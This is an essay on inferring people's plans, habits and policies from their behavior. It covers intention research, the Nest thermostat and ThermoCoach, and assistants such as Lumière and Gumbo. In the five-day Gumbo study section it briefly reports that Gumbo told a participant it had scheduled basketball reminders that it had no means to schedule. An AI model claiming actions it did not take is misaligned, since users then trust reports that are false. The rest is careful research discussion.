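Sheeran and Webb conclude that the best sign that someone will carry out an intention is its stability, meaning that she gives similar answers when asked on different occasions. Stability is a better sign than how certain she says she is, and it made a difference even in a study with six years between measurements. An assistant that hears the same rule in March and in May therefore has better evidence that the person will follow it than one that hears a single emphatic statement.

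### Why people don't do what they intended

Some people fail to act on their intentions because they forget to. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds. When the experimenters divided the participants' attention, 24% forgot. If a reminder is enough to make someone act, she probably still had the intention.

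Some people have second thoughts when the moment comes because they set their goal while calm or well fed and did not allow for how they would feel later. A conflict between what people want and what they think they should do can also lead them to justify giving in. Sheeran and Webb conclude that people sometimes undermine their own intentions willingly. This makes it hard to say whether someone has broken her policy or revised it.

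Sheeran and Webb distinguish temptations from distractions, citing Hofmann and colleagues (2012). A distraction uses up time or effort needed to carry out the intention, whereas a temptation is an invitation to do the opposite. An urgent phone call that makes someone miss her run is a distraction, and the doughnut shop on Alice's route is a temptation. Neither shows that the person has no policy, but a record of missed runs would not show which one was the cause.

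People also act more reliably on intentions that come from their own beliefs about an action than on those that come from social pressure, and more reliably when they expect to regret not acting. But announcing an intention can make someone less likely to act on it when it concerns the kind of person she wants to be. Once others have noticed, she may feel that she already is that person and has less need to act. If a user tells her colleagues that she is "a runner now", her assistant has a clear statement of her policy, but announcing it may have made her less likely to follow it.

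### Actions that begin out of habit

Other researchers interrupt people during the day and ask what they are doing. This method, called experience sampling or ecological momentary assessment, depends less on memory than a questionnaire does. For *How habitual is everyday life* (2025), Rebar, Vincent and colleagues sent 105 people in Britain and Australia six prompts a day for a week. According to the news report *Life on autopilot* (2025), they collected 3,755 answers, about 85% of those possible.

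At each prompt in Rebar and colleagues' study, participants reported what they were doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how automatically they were doing it, and how much they had wanted to do it. Rebar and colleagues found that people started 65% of their actions out of habit and carried out 88% of their actions habitually. Someone may decide to drive to a new shop and still change gear without thinking, so the 65% figure is the relevant one for inferring why a person acted.

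The study counted 76% of actions as intended. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) reports that 46% were both habitual and intentional, and *Life on autopilot* reports that 17% were habitual but not intended. By subtraction, about 30% were intended but not habitual, and about 7% were neither.

| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Started out of habit | 46% | 17% |
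| Not started out of habit | 30% | 7% |

On these figures, people intended roughly seven in ten of their habitual actions and eight in ten of their other actions. Knowing that an action was habitual is therefore little help in judging whether the person meant to do it. One reason is that many habits begin as intentions. CQUniversity gives the example of someone who deliberately switches from cereal to overnight oats and soon makes them without thinking. According to Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, a habit takes about two months of daily repetition to form, although one study found a range of 4 to 335 days.

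But the question about intention measured how much people had wanted to do what they were doing. A dieter enjoying a biscuit could truthfully give a high answer. The 76% therefore measures how far people's actions matched something close to what they wanted at the time, and doesn't show how often they kept to their policies. The answers are also self-reports from volunteers, and a week is too short to cover monthly routines.

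Having people record their intentions in advance in a diary comes closer to measuring plans. In *Why do we forget*, participants listed two intentions each evening for the following day, then reported the next evening whether they had carried them out. About 31% of the intentions were administrative or household tasks, such as paying a bill, and 26% concerned work or study. But the researchers asked for tasks outside the person's routine, so the method largely leaves out policies, which apply repeatedly.

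Sheeran and Webb report that intentions predict a behavior better as people first gain experience with it, because experience makes intentions more stable. After a certain point, intentions predict it less well, because familiar cues start to trigger the behavior directly. An observer with years of records may therefore predict a person's behavior very well without knowing whether she would choose it today.

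### Whether observers can tell a plan from a habit

Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people consider habit when predicting what someone else will do, in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. In the first experiment, 264 adults watched a figure on a map take the shortest route home from work either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Someone planning efficiently would take it, but someone acting out of habit might still go the old way.

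After two trips, 94% of participants predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight trips, 86% still did. Gershman and colleagues compare this with research on virtual mazes, in which most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. Gershman's participants seem to have overestimated how much people plan, although the comparison is indirect because the tasks differed.

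Participants thought of habit more readily once they had something to explain. When they learned that the commuter had ignored the shortcut, 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight mentioned habit or routine. In a later version, the question mentioned habit, and participants thought the old route was more likely the more days the commuter had taken it. The number of days made no significant difference when the question did not mention habit.

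Three further experiments used a story about a man starting a new job whose colleagues warn him that his office doorknob jams if he turns it counterclockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counterclockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). They used three cues.

| Cue | Situation | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Past experience | Knobs at home turn clockwise | 83 |
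| | Knobs at home turn counterclockwise | 41 |
| Speed, with counterclockwise knobs at home | He hesitates first | 64 |
| | He acts at once | 33 |
| Mental load, averaged over both kinds of knob | He is free of distracting thoughts | 67 |
| | He is thinking hard about a meeting | 54 |

Laboratory research on real choices supports these cues. Gershman and colleagues cite evidence that repetition strengthens habits, and that people who respond quickly or have a lot on their minds tend to act more habitually. But their own participants judged invented characters, so the experiments show which cues people use, not how often those judgments are right.

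A calendar assistant has records of the user's past refusals and how full her day is, and it could time how long she takes to click "decline". But speed doesn't distinguish a habit from a firm policy, because neither requires her to think about each invitation.

An older experiment with rats suggests a better test. Gershman and colleagues describe how Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but those with extensive training continued. To apply this test to a person, an observer has to know the reason for the behavior and wait until it no longer holds. For the user who takes her daughter to school, that means waiting for the school holidays. If she still declines early meetings then, she may be acting from habit, or her policy may have another reason that the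 assistant doesn't know.

Asking a user why she did something may not reveal the actual cause. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied 809 adults who had a chance to help in an online experiment and 112 American students who recorded their coffee drinking. In both studies, people underestimated the role of habit in their own behavior and preferred to explain it by inner states such as mood. A user who clicks "decline" out of habit may sincerely say that she did it because she was tired.

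### Whether people have settled policies at all

Measuring a gap between intention and behavior requires that people have intentions in the first place. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), the philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that people have the kind of policies that Bratman's theory requires. On that theory, a self-governing policy represents where a person stands only if it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. Millgram argues that people's policies should rarely be this consistent. Children pick up policies from parents, television and friends, and there is no reason to expect these sources to agree. To sort out the conflicts later, a person would need some settled view of her own, and the theory was supposed to explain where that view comes from.

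Millgram also argues that people organize their lives in segments. Someone may be a philosopher for some years, then a journalist, then a media consultant, with a different set of policies in each role. His most serious example is a Jewish professor in Germany in the 1930s who follows his mentor's advice, ignores outlandish rumors and keeps politics out of career decisions. These policies served him well in his profession, but he has to abandon them to survive, and none of them includes an instruction to do so.

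In his review of Bratman's later essays, Millgram writes that many people don't seem to care much about governing themselves. They let others run their lives, or take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. If he is right, regularities in such a person's calendar may reflect her manager's policies rather than her own.

These are arguments from examples, and Millgram does not measure how many people they fit. He also accepts that policies work well within a stable job or social role, and a calendar assistant may only need to infer its user's policies for her present job. But Millgram points out that old habits persist after a person adopts a new policy, so that she has to catch herself and think, "No, that's not my policy anymore." When the user changes jobs, her habits could therefore mislead the assistant, because for a while they will be evidence of policies she has given up.

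A person who often acts against a policy may still hold it. In *Do habits always override intentions*, a study of snacking over two weeks, people with stronger snacking habits ate more snacks and people with stronger intentions to avoid snacks ate fewer. Habit and intention were only weakly negatively correlated, which suggests that some participants had both a strong habit and a strong intention to avoid snacks. Such a person has a policy against snacking but regularly breaks it. The study recorded totals, so it could not show whether habit or intention prevailed on any one occasion.

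This reply explains lapses but doesn't remove the conflicts Millgram describes. A user might have policies of taking no meetings before ten and of never refusing her director. Her calendar would show exceptions to the first policy whenever her director invites her to an earlier meeting. An assistant could learn that pattern and predict her answers without knowing which policy she would give up if she had to choose.

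### Signs of a broken policy

If a person can break a policy and still hold it, an observer needs a way to tell a broken policy from no policy. What the person does before or after the lapse often shows the difference. Someone with no rule about mornings accepts a nine o'clock meeting and thinks no more about it, while someone who has one may regret accepting, make excuses, try to repair the damage or take steps to prevent another lapse. Psychologists call such preventive steps precommitment.

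| Sign | Example | What an assistant with access to mail and calendar could see | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | She wishes she had said no | Nothing, unless she mentions it | The meeting went badly |
| Excuse | "I don't normally do this, but the client is in Tokyo" | The message | She is being polite |
| Repair | She moves the next meeting in the series to eleven | The change | She has another appointment at nine |
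| Precommitment | She blocks out every morning until ten | The blocks, before any invitation arrives | Her employer asked her to |

Accepting an invitation while calling it an exception can be better evidence of a policy than refusing without explanation. Suppose there is a 0.50 probability that a user has a policy of keeping mornings free, and that she accepts a morning invitation with probability 0.3 if she has the policy and 0.6 if she doesn't. If she refuses without explanation, the probability that she has the policy rises to 0.64, and if she accepts without explanation, it falls to 0.33. But if she accepts and adds "just this once, I normally keep mornings free", and people who accept are fifteen times as likely to say this if they have the policy, the probability rises to 0.88.

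People have an interest in making excuses, so their excuses should be treated with some caution. Participants in one of the doorknob experiments read that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague in the office all day. They rated his blame at 48 out of 100 if his knobs at home turned that way and 69 if they didn't. Blaming a habit can make someone look better, whether or not the habit was the cause. Millgram observes that other people have to be able to check an excuse for it to serve its social purpose. An assistant can check some excuses, for example by looking at whether the user kept her other mornings free.

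Precommitment is probably the most useful of the four signs for an assistant. It takes some effort, it often leaves a record, and people usually have little reason to do it unless they expect to be tempted or pressured. But an assistant that reads only mail and calendars would miss some cases, such as Rebar's example of an evening snacker who stays out of the kitchen, or the detour Beth took to avoid the doughnuts.

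The absence of all four signs is harder to interpret. Sheeran and Webb describe an "ostrich problem", in which people avoid checking their progress to keep a favorable view of themselves. A user who has broken her spending rule may stop opening her bank statements, and one who has broken her diet may stop recording her meals. An assistant could interpret this as indifference, but she may have stopped because she still cares about the rule.

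## How the Nest thermostat infers a household's schedule

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in the United States in October 2011. It infers the temperature a household wants at each hour of the week from occasional turns of its dial, then heats or cools the home to match. Each entry in its schedule amounts to a guess about a policy, such as keeping the house at 70°F (21°C) on weekday evenings. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed people who lived with the Nest. They describe it as the first mass-market thermostat in the country to use machine learning.

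### From an empty schedule to a settled one

The learning feature, Auto-Schedule, starts with no schedule. Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) explains that in early trials, people who received a default schedule adjusted it so much that they used more energy than if they had started with none. They also disliked having the thermostat choose a temperature they had never set. Auto-Schedule therefore uses only temperatures that someone in the house has selected.

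Google now sells the thermostat, and Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* explains the procedure for the third generation and earlier:

1. On the first day, the thermostat holds whatever temperature someone selects until someone changes it, and adds that choice to the schedule.
2. From the second day, it follows the schedule so far and adds further changes. It also begins to estimate when people are home, from how often they adjust the temperature or walk past.
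3. After about a week, a single change no longer alters the schedule. The thermostat waits for at least two similar changes, and the days on which they fall determine how widely it applies them.

The table gives Google's rules for the third step, with a passing cause that could trigger each one.

| Two similar changes on | New setting applies to | Possible passing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday | A child home with a fever |
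| Two Mondays in a row | Every Monday | Two visits from a decorator |
| Saturday and Sunday | Both weekend days | A party and the cleaning up |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days | A weekend guest |

A separate feature, Auto-Away, overrides the schedule when the house seems empty. In the version Yang and Newman studied, it took effect after about two hours without movement near the thermostat.

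### A weekend guest read as a rule

In one study, a man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The Nest then treated the cooler setting as something he would want every day.

Google's rules can lead to such a mistake. Suppose a family cools its house to 76°F on summer evenings. The daughter visits on Friday and Saturday, and her parents set the thermostat to 72°F at six o'clock on both days. She leaves on Sunday morning, but because the changes fell on a Friday and a Saturday, the thermostat now cools the house to 72°F at six every evening.

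Waiting for two changes keeps a single stray turn of the dial from altering the schedule. But two changes, like the three refused meetings, could reflect either a policy or a temporary reason. Sunday evening should be more informative, because the daughter has gone. If the thermostat had not learned a schedule, the parents might have left the temperature at 76°F, which would show that the cooler setting had been for her. Instead, the thermostat sets 72°F itself, and it gets evidence of its mistake only if someone changes the setting.

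In the first week, the Nest can apply a single temperature change to every weekday. *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014) quotes an owner who had set 75°F at 4:30 on a Wednesday and found the same setting on the other four weekdays. He checked the schedule from time to time and changed back any entries he didn't want.

### What owners did about the mistakes

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 19 households in 2012. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks, recording when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Most were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because it was attractive and they could control it from a phone. Nine said it remembered their settings well enough, and many of them had regular routines or kept to steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

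The father of the pregnant daughter was content with his Nest in February. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it because he couldn't train it to make different assumptions. He said his family did not "live by the clock".

Another owner adjusted the temperature constantly in the first week because it was fun. The resulting schedule was "all over the map", so he erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Later he deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had saved, and found that it had stopped learning. He finally entered the whole schedule by hand, and suspected that he had caused the problem himself. His first week suggests that learning fastest at the start is a weakness, because people are still playing with the new gadget then and their behavior is least typical.

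A third participant had the opposite complaint and called the Nest "arrogant". This person would set it to 75°F and want it to stay there for the evening, but the thermostat would change it back. A turn of the dial doesn't show how long a person wants the change to last, which was at least until bedtime for this owner and no more than a few days for the father.

Yang and Newman suggest letting users flag unusual changes so that the thermostat doesn't learn from them. Like the message "Sorry, awful week", a flag would immediately distinguish a change made for a temporary reason from one that reflects a policy. But they point out that users may not know at the time that a change is exceptional, and that it is unclear when to ask them afterwards. They doubt that more sensors would remove the need for such help, because some events are too rare to form a pattern.

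Of the 19 people mainly in charge of a thermostat, 18 were men, and participants tended to be affluent and good with technology. Their Nests used the original learning procedure, which Nest Labs redesigned in November 2014. The interviews show what kinds of mistakes occurred, but not how common those mistakes are in homes with later versions.

### Two people and one dial

A thermostat records a single series of changes that may come from everyone in the house, whereas the calendar assistant could treat each declined meeting as its user's own decision. One of Yang and Newman's participants, who lived with two other people, wondered how the Nest would interpret adjustments by all three.

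Suppose a couple's thermostat records eight evening settings, four at 72°F and four at 76°F. Perhaps neither partner has a settled preference, and both choose between the two temperatures at random. Or perhaps one partner always wants 72°F, the other always wants 76°F, and each is equally likely to set the dial on any given evening. Both explanations give any particular sequence of eight settings a probability of 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, so the record is not evidence for one over the other.

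Now suppose the thermostat knows that only one partner was home each evening, and that every setting matched the temperature that partner prefers under the second explanation. If people with steady preferences choose their own temperature nine times in ten when alone, the second explanation gives the eight settings a probability of 0.9⁸, or 0.43, which is 110 times their probability under the first. The settings were useless as evidence without knowing who was home, but now they strongly favor the second explanation. Yang and Newman note that a device could fairly easily sense who was home, but the Nest did not use this information.

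Even if two partners both have steady preferences, the thermostat's record may not reflect them equally. If one partner turns the dial as soon as the room is a degree too warm and the other puts up with four degrees, most of the recorded adjustments will be the first partner's, and the thermostat would learn mainly that partner's preferences.

Knowing what each person wants also doesn't settle whose wishes the schedule should follow. A professor in the study, who had two children, entered his schedule by hand to keep his family's changes out of it. He thought they set the temperature needlessly high or low and often forgot to adjust it when they went out. His schedule reflected only his own policy. Some households may have no shared policy to infer because their members continue to disagree about the temperature.

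### What an untouched dial means

People don't turn the dial very often. In a six-week trial by Nest Labs, users of the redesigned Auto-Schedule adjusted the temperature about 31 times on average and users of the original about 33 times, or between five and six times a week. A schedule with four settings a day has 28 entries a week, so users would adjust each entry only about once every five weeks. If the thermostat waited for several changes to the same entry, learning would take months, which helps explain why it extends changes made on two evenings to the whole week.

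The redesigned version also treats a lack of changes as evidence that people are satisfied, but people leave the dial alone for other reasons too. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than change the setting. Another woman, in Yang and colleagues' study of ordinary thermostats, forgot to turn the heating back up from 64°F to 70°F. She noticed only after her husband had come home two days in a row and remarked on the cold.

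People also stop paying attention to the schedule. In 2013, Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the original households, who had by then owned a Nest for 12 to 21 months. Many could not remember when they had last checked the schedule, which had mostly stopped changing. When asked to look at it, people in four of the nine households found that the device was not doing what they had believed. Two of them had not complained because they did not know what was happening. One man's air conditioning had been running at weekends while he was away. Another had two Nests, one of which had no schedule although its learning feature was on.

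The schedule also influences the changes people make. A household that gets 72°F automatically has no reason to ask for it, and one that dislikes 72°F may turn the dial only because the schedule set that temperature. When Nest Labs tested its new procedure on past records, it used homes that had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installation, because their changes were better evidence of what people wanted than changes made in response to a learned schedule.

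Some thermostat changes don't show what temperature the person wants. Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) observes that many people choose an exaggerated setting, hoping to heat or cool the house faster, which doesn't work. Someone who sets 80°F on a cold morning may want 70°F. As with the caller who phones the hospital to reach Kathy, an observer has to know about the person's mistaken belief to recognize the goal.

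The changes also reflect what people want at the moment more than what they have planned. All the Nest owners said they bought the device partly to save energy, but Yang and colleagues found that owners often chose comfort over saving. One described waking up freezing and turning up the heat from an iPad beside the bed. A thermostat that learns from such changes may never detect his plan to use less energy. For other owners the changes may be a fair guide, because several said outright that they cared more about comfort.

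Surveys are also an imperfect way to measure how well the learning works. In the Nest Labs trial, half the participants kept the original procedure but believed they had received a new one. In a survey afterwards, 36% of respondents in this group said they preferred the new version, compared with 46% of respondents who had used it.

### ThermoCoach and the choice of four schedules

ThermoCoach, a system developed by researchers in Virginia and Michigan, proposed schedules and let the household decide. According to *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats* (Mather, 2015), Mark Newman, one of the developers, had found that people may be tempted to give an automatic device full control and then stop checking whether it saves energy.

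*How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that recommends thermostat schedules. For six weeks, motion sensors and Bluetooth tags recorded when people were home, and a program estimated the probability that the house was occupied at each time of day. Using the household's existing settings as a guide to comfort, the program then created three new schedules that let the house grow warmer when it was likely to be empty. An email showed these alongside the current schedule, with estimated savings of 5%, 7% and 10% and a note on how much less comfortable each would be. The household could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or do nothing.

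The researchers tested the system in Virginia in the summer of 2014. Every home received a Nest thermostat. One group programmed it by hand, a second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and a third programmed it by hand and received a single ThermoCoach email in August. The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the first group and 12.4% more than the second. Pisharoty's thesis on the trial, *ThermoCoach* (2014), reports that, compared with manual programming, costs were 5% lower with ThermoCoach and 7% higher with schedules learned by the Nest.

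Lower energy use doesn't show that ThermoCoach modeled its households better, because it was designed to save energy, whereas Nest Labs says its thermostat gives high priority to comfort. The households' decisions are better evidence. Eight of the 13 households that received the email adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 households had kept the same temperature day and night. All six of those that received the email switched to a varying schedule, and none of the other nine did.

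One of the six belonged to a man named Jim, who had kept his house at 76°F at nearly all times because he had grown up believing that a constant setting used the least energy. When the email suggested otherwise, he tried the mildest of the new schedules. Someone who looked only at his old settings would naturally conclude that he liked a constant temperature, when he was trying to save energy and was mistaken about how.

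Households that rejected or changed the suggestions supplied information the sensors had missed. Laura kept rabbits, and the system had proposed letting the house reach 87°F when no people were home. Emma's family refused because the schedule would have made their nights warmer, and she was already having hot flashes. Amy chose the mildest option because her husband was home for the summer with an injury. She knew this was temporary, but the sensors could record only that someone was home. A lack of response was ambiguous, since one participant who adopted nothing was too busy to set up a new schedule and another did not remember receiving the email.

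The trial covered one email and one summer, with highly educated participants who mostly wanted to save energy. The ThermoCoach group had 13 homes, so a few unusual households could have affected the savings considerably.

### Approving a schedule and living with it

The fourth-generation Nest replaces Auto-Schedule with a feature called Smart Schedule, which can ask before it changes anything. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three settings:

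- With Automatic, the thermostat changes the schedule and then notifies the user.
- With Suggestions, it proposes each change, and the user accepts or rejects it.
- With Off, it leaves the schedule alone.

Smart Schedule still learns from temperature adjustments. It can also use the phone's location or the thermostat's motion sensor to change when night-time settings start and to add energy-saving settings. If a household's routine changes significantly, the user can erase what the thermostat has learned, so that evidence from an old job or school year no longer affects the schedule.

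With Suggestions, the parents of the visiting daughter could reject a proposal to cool the house to 72°F every evening, rather than discover the rule when the room got cold. But the thermostat could not infer from the rejection alone that the cooler evenings had been for a guest, or that the parents would want them again on her next visit.

A user's acceptance of a schedule can also mislead, because the user approves it once and it may then run for months. Liz, a participant in the ThermoCoach trial, accepted a suggested schedule and believed that it suited her home. In her final interview, she learned that it let the temperature rise to 83°F. She then remembered seeing that number on the thermostat and repeatedly turning it down, without connecting it to the schedule she had approved. Liz proposed that the system detect when a user keeps overriding an accepted schedule, tell the user and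 suggest another.

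## Inferring plans from computer use, from the Office Assistant to general user models

The Nest had little data beyond what it got from a dial, a motion sensor and a clock. A program that monitors a computer screen has access to messages, drafts, searches and purchases, which contain far more evidence of what a person is planning, but also much that is unrelated to any plan.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

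In 1993, Microsoft researchers started Lumière, a project to infer what help people need with office software. They began by testing whether human experts could do this, as Horvitz, Breese and colleagues describe in *The Lumière Project* (2013, first published in 1998). The experts sat in a separate room, watched the screens of people working in Excel, and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

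The experts could identify users' goals but were usually unsure of them. When the experts guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which the experts then saw as a sign that they had guessed right. An assistant that learns from how people respond to its suggestions could make the same mistake.

The researchers then built a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. A user's needs affect what she does, so the program can reason backward from her actions to her needs. For example, a pause after a search through several menus makes it more likely that she wants help, although she may just have been distracted. Goals change quickly, so older actions count for less. For some evidence, the researchers used a half-life measured in the user's later actions. With a half-life of ten actions, a menu search 30 actions ago would have an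 eighth of its original influence.

The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined evidence from her words and her actions. It also kept a lasting profile of her skills and offered help without being asked when the probability that she wanted it passed a threshold she could set.

The Office Assistant, which Microsoft shipped with Office 97, kept the prototype's Bayesian inference and extended it to up to thousands of goals per application. But as Horvitz and colleagues explain, it had no lasting profile of the user, considered only a few recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. It also didn't calculate when to offer help, so it showed its inferences only when the user asked. Neither version tried to infer plans that extended beyond the software. The prototype kept a profile between sessions, but only of the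 user's skills.

Recent language models can describe a user's goal in free text instead of choosing it from a list, as Lumière did. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) asked two people and two models to work out each assigned task from a recording of someone carrying it out on a website or Android phone.

| Observer | Correct on websites | Correct on phones |
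|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better, but some of the human errors came from evidence missing from the recordings, which a better model can't supply. If someone whose task is to turn on Wi-Fi opens the settings and finds it already on, the recording looks as if she only wanted to see the settings. On phones, the two people agreed 94% of the time, so agreement between observers was a poor guide to whether they were right. Berkovitch and colleagues also assumed that every recording showed a completed task, but people often abandon tasks on their own computers.

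### From screenshots to statements about a person

Horvitz returned to the problem with researchers at Stanford. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, describe a program that builds up a collection of short statements about a person, such as "User is learning to play guitar". The statements can be about anything, including what the person knows, prefers or is doing. The program builds the collection in five steps:

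1. **Observe.** When the user types or clicks, the program takes a screenshot. A model that can process images transcribes the screen and describes what the user has been doing.
2. **Audit.** A language model judges whether the user would want the program to keep this information, and blocks it if not.
3. **Propose.** The language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a statement, and scores it for confidence and for how quickly it will go out of date.
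4. **Retrieve.** The program searches for earlier statements with similar wording, favoring recent and varied ones. The language model then sorts them into nearly identical, related and unrelated.
5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites related statements in light of the old and new evidence, and scores them again.

In one example, the program starts with the statement that a user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then records, also with a confidence of 6, that the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revises the original statement to say that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, and raises the confidence to 10.

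The program treats a 10 as a probability of 1, which Bayes' rule would not give after two uncertain observations. The program has the language model write down a number for how well the evidence supports the statement, instead of calculating likelihoods. Shaikh and colleagues chose this method because the probabilities that models assign to their own text tend to be overconfident. They also instruct the model to be conservative, since an application can be on the screen without the user paying attention to it. A high score requires direct evidence that the user is engaged with something.

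The decay score is meant to separate lasting facts from passing ones. "User is a PhD student" should hold for years, and "User is eating ice cream" for a few minutes. When the program searches its statements, it multiplies each one's relevance by

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days).

Under this formula, a lasting fact needs a low decay score. However, the paper elsewhere gives "is a PhD student" the highest score, 1.0, and "is debugging a memory leak" a score of 0.6, which would make the first statement fade faster than the second. Even the lowest score on this scale, 0.1, halves a statement's weight every three and a half days. A rule about lending money to relatives could fade long before it next applied, although the program keeps old statements and can search them without the decay penalty.

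A language model can estimate how long a degree takes from general information about degrees. Such information is less helpful for interpreting "User declines morning meetings", which could describe one bad week or a rule the user has kept for ten years.

### From a wedding invitation to a suit rental

Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant, Gumbo, that uses the statements to look for ways to help. In their main example, a user receives an invitation to a friend's wedding.

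| Statement about the user | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Has an invitation to a friend's wedding | 1.0 | The invitation is on the screen |
| Is likely going to the wedding in Chicago | 0.8 | The invitation |
| Owns no suitable formal wear | 0.6 | Recent visits to clothing sites |
| Needs to keep to a budget | 0.5 | Recent checks of a bank account |
| Needs to buy or rent a suit | 0.4 | A guess from the invitation |

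From statements like these, the language model generates five suggestions, such as searching for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. It then estimates the probability P that the user will find a suggestion useful, its benefit B, the cost C of interrupting with an unwanted suggestion, and the cost M of failing to help when the user needs it. Gumbo shows the suggestion if

P × B − (1 − P) × C > −P × M,

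which is equivalent to P > C / (B + C + M).

If the benefit is 8, the penalty for interrupting is 3 and the penalty for failing to help is 5, the probability only has to exceed 3/16, or about 0.19. If attending the wedding, lacking formal wear and needing to save money were independent, the chance that all three were true would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.24. The suggestion would therefore be worth showing even though at least one of the three is probably false. In practice, so many suggestions passed this test that the developers limited Gumbo to one a minute.

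Gumbo then searches for rental shops and reports what it finds, but it doesn't order a suit. A guess is good enough for a search, because the user can ignore the results. The guess doesn't establish that the user plans to rent a suit, since the user may have been planning to borrow one or decline the invitation. Gumbo has inferred what a person in this situation usually needs, much as the railway clerk expected people at his desk to want a train.

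### What 18 people said about their own statements

To test the statements, Shaikh and colleagues asked 18 people to run the program on their last 200 emails. Each person judged whether ten statements from the full program, and ten from each of two simpler versions, were true. Participants judged 76.15% of the full program's statements true, including all of those with the highest confidence.

The simpler versions were almost as accurate, at 73.28% without retrieval and 74.41% without retrieval or revision, and the differences were not significant. But when people compared statements directly, they preferred the full program's 62% of the time, compared with 46% and 42% for the other two. Retrieval and revision therefore seem to have improved something other than accuracy, perhaps by making the statements less obvious.

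Confidence was less informative than the perfect result at the top suggests. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower is better. The full program scored 0.17, and giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. Most of the error came from giving true statements too little confidence, which the researchers consider the safer mistake.

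They did not report accuracy separately for different types of statement, so the figures don't show how well the program infers plans or policies. High confidence requires direct evidence on the screen, so the statements that were always right were probably mostly plain facts. Plans and policies usually take more guesswork. The inferred need for a suit, for example, had a confidence of only 0.4.

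People also accepted statements that would be true of many others, for example that they value their privacy. One participant said that people should use the program instead of asking for zodiac signs. The study had no control in which people judged statements based on someone else's email, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy reflected knowledge of the individual.

The errors often came from assuming that an inbox represents a person's whole life. Some models gave too much weight to one hobby or a recent purchase. One participant's model treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests. Even a statement that seems right can go beyond the evidence. The program inferred from one person's occasional delivery orders that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it, but someone who orders food when ill or working late would have the same emails.

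### Five days with the assistant

Shaikh and colleagues then had five people use Gumbo for five days. It watched their screens silently for the first day and made suggestions for the other four. People judged 79% of a sample of statements to be true. The Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would result from assigning every statement a confidence of 0.5.

A quarter of the suggestions earned one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale. The most impressive one concerned a participant's plan to move across the country. Gumbo inferred the roommate, the budget and the move-in date, then produced a schedule that worked backward from that date. Much of this information came from a conversation with the roommate, half of which wasn't in English. People planning something together have to write much of it down, like the traveler whose spouse needs to know the arrival time.

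Gumbo also used more general patterns. It gave one participant a paper outline in the format they always used to explore new ideas. Another participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few honeymoon ideas instead of a complete itinerary. Both participants confirmed the patterns, the first as a habit and the second as a preference.

Other suggestions arrived too late, when the user was already finishing the task. About a fifth were on the right track, but Gumbo couldn't carry them out. It told one participant that it had scheduled reminders for a basketball game, which it had no way to do. Another participant had long meant to listen to a podcast that an advisor had recommended. Gumbo inferred this intention correctly, but its notes on the podcast were poor because it had not listened to it. The notes still prompted the participant to listen.

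Privacy concerns limited what the study could show. The ethics board allowed only five participants, all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, because users had to trust whoever was running the program. The models were also less capable than the best commercial ones, because the researchers used models they could run on their own servers. One participant wondered at first whether to be careful about what to say, and people who hold back provide less typical evidence. In the email study, participants had withheld judgment on seven of the 180 statements they considered too private.

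### Why a true statement may not describe a policy

One participant confirmed the statement that he or she "prioritizes communicating with their advisor over other people". This could describe a self-governing policy of giving the advisor's requests more weight than anyone else's. But the participant was preparing for a qualifying exam that week, which is a good temporary reason to answer an advisor first. The statement would be true in either case, so the participant's confirmation doesn't show whether there was a policy.

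What it takes to verify a statement depends on what it claims.

| Statement | What would check it |
|---|---|
| "User is writing the applications section" | The screen at that moment |
| "User is a PhD student" | A university record, or asking once |
| "User needs a suit for the wedding" | Whether the user buys, rents or borrows one |
| "User puts the advisor first" | Which message the user answers first on an ordinary week, when someone else's is urgent |

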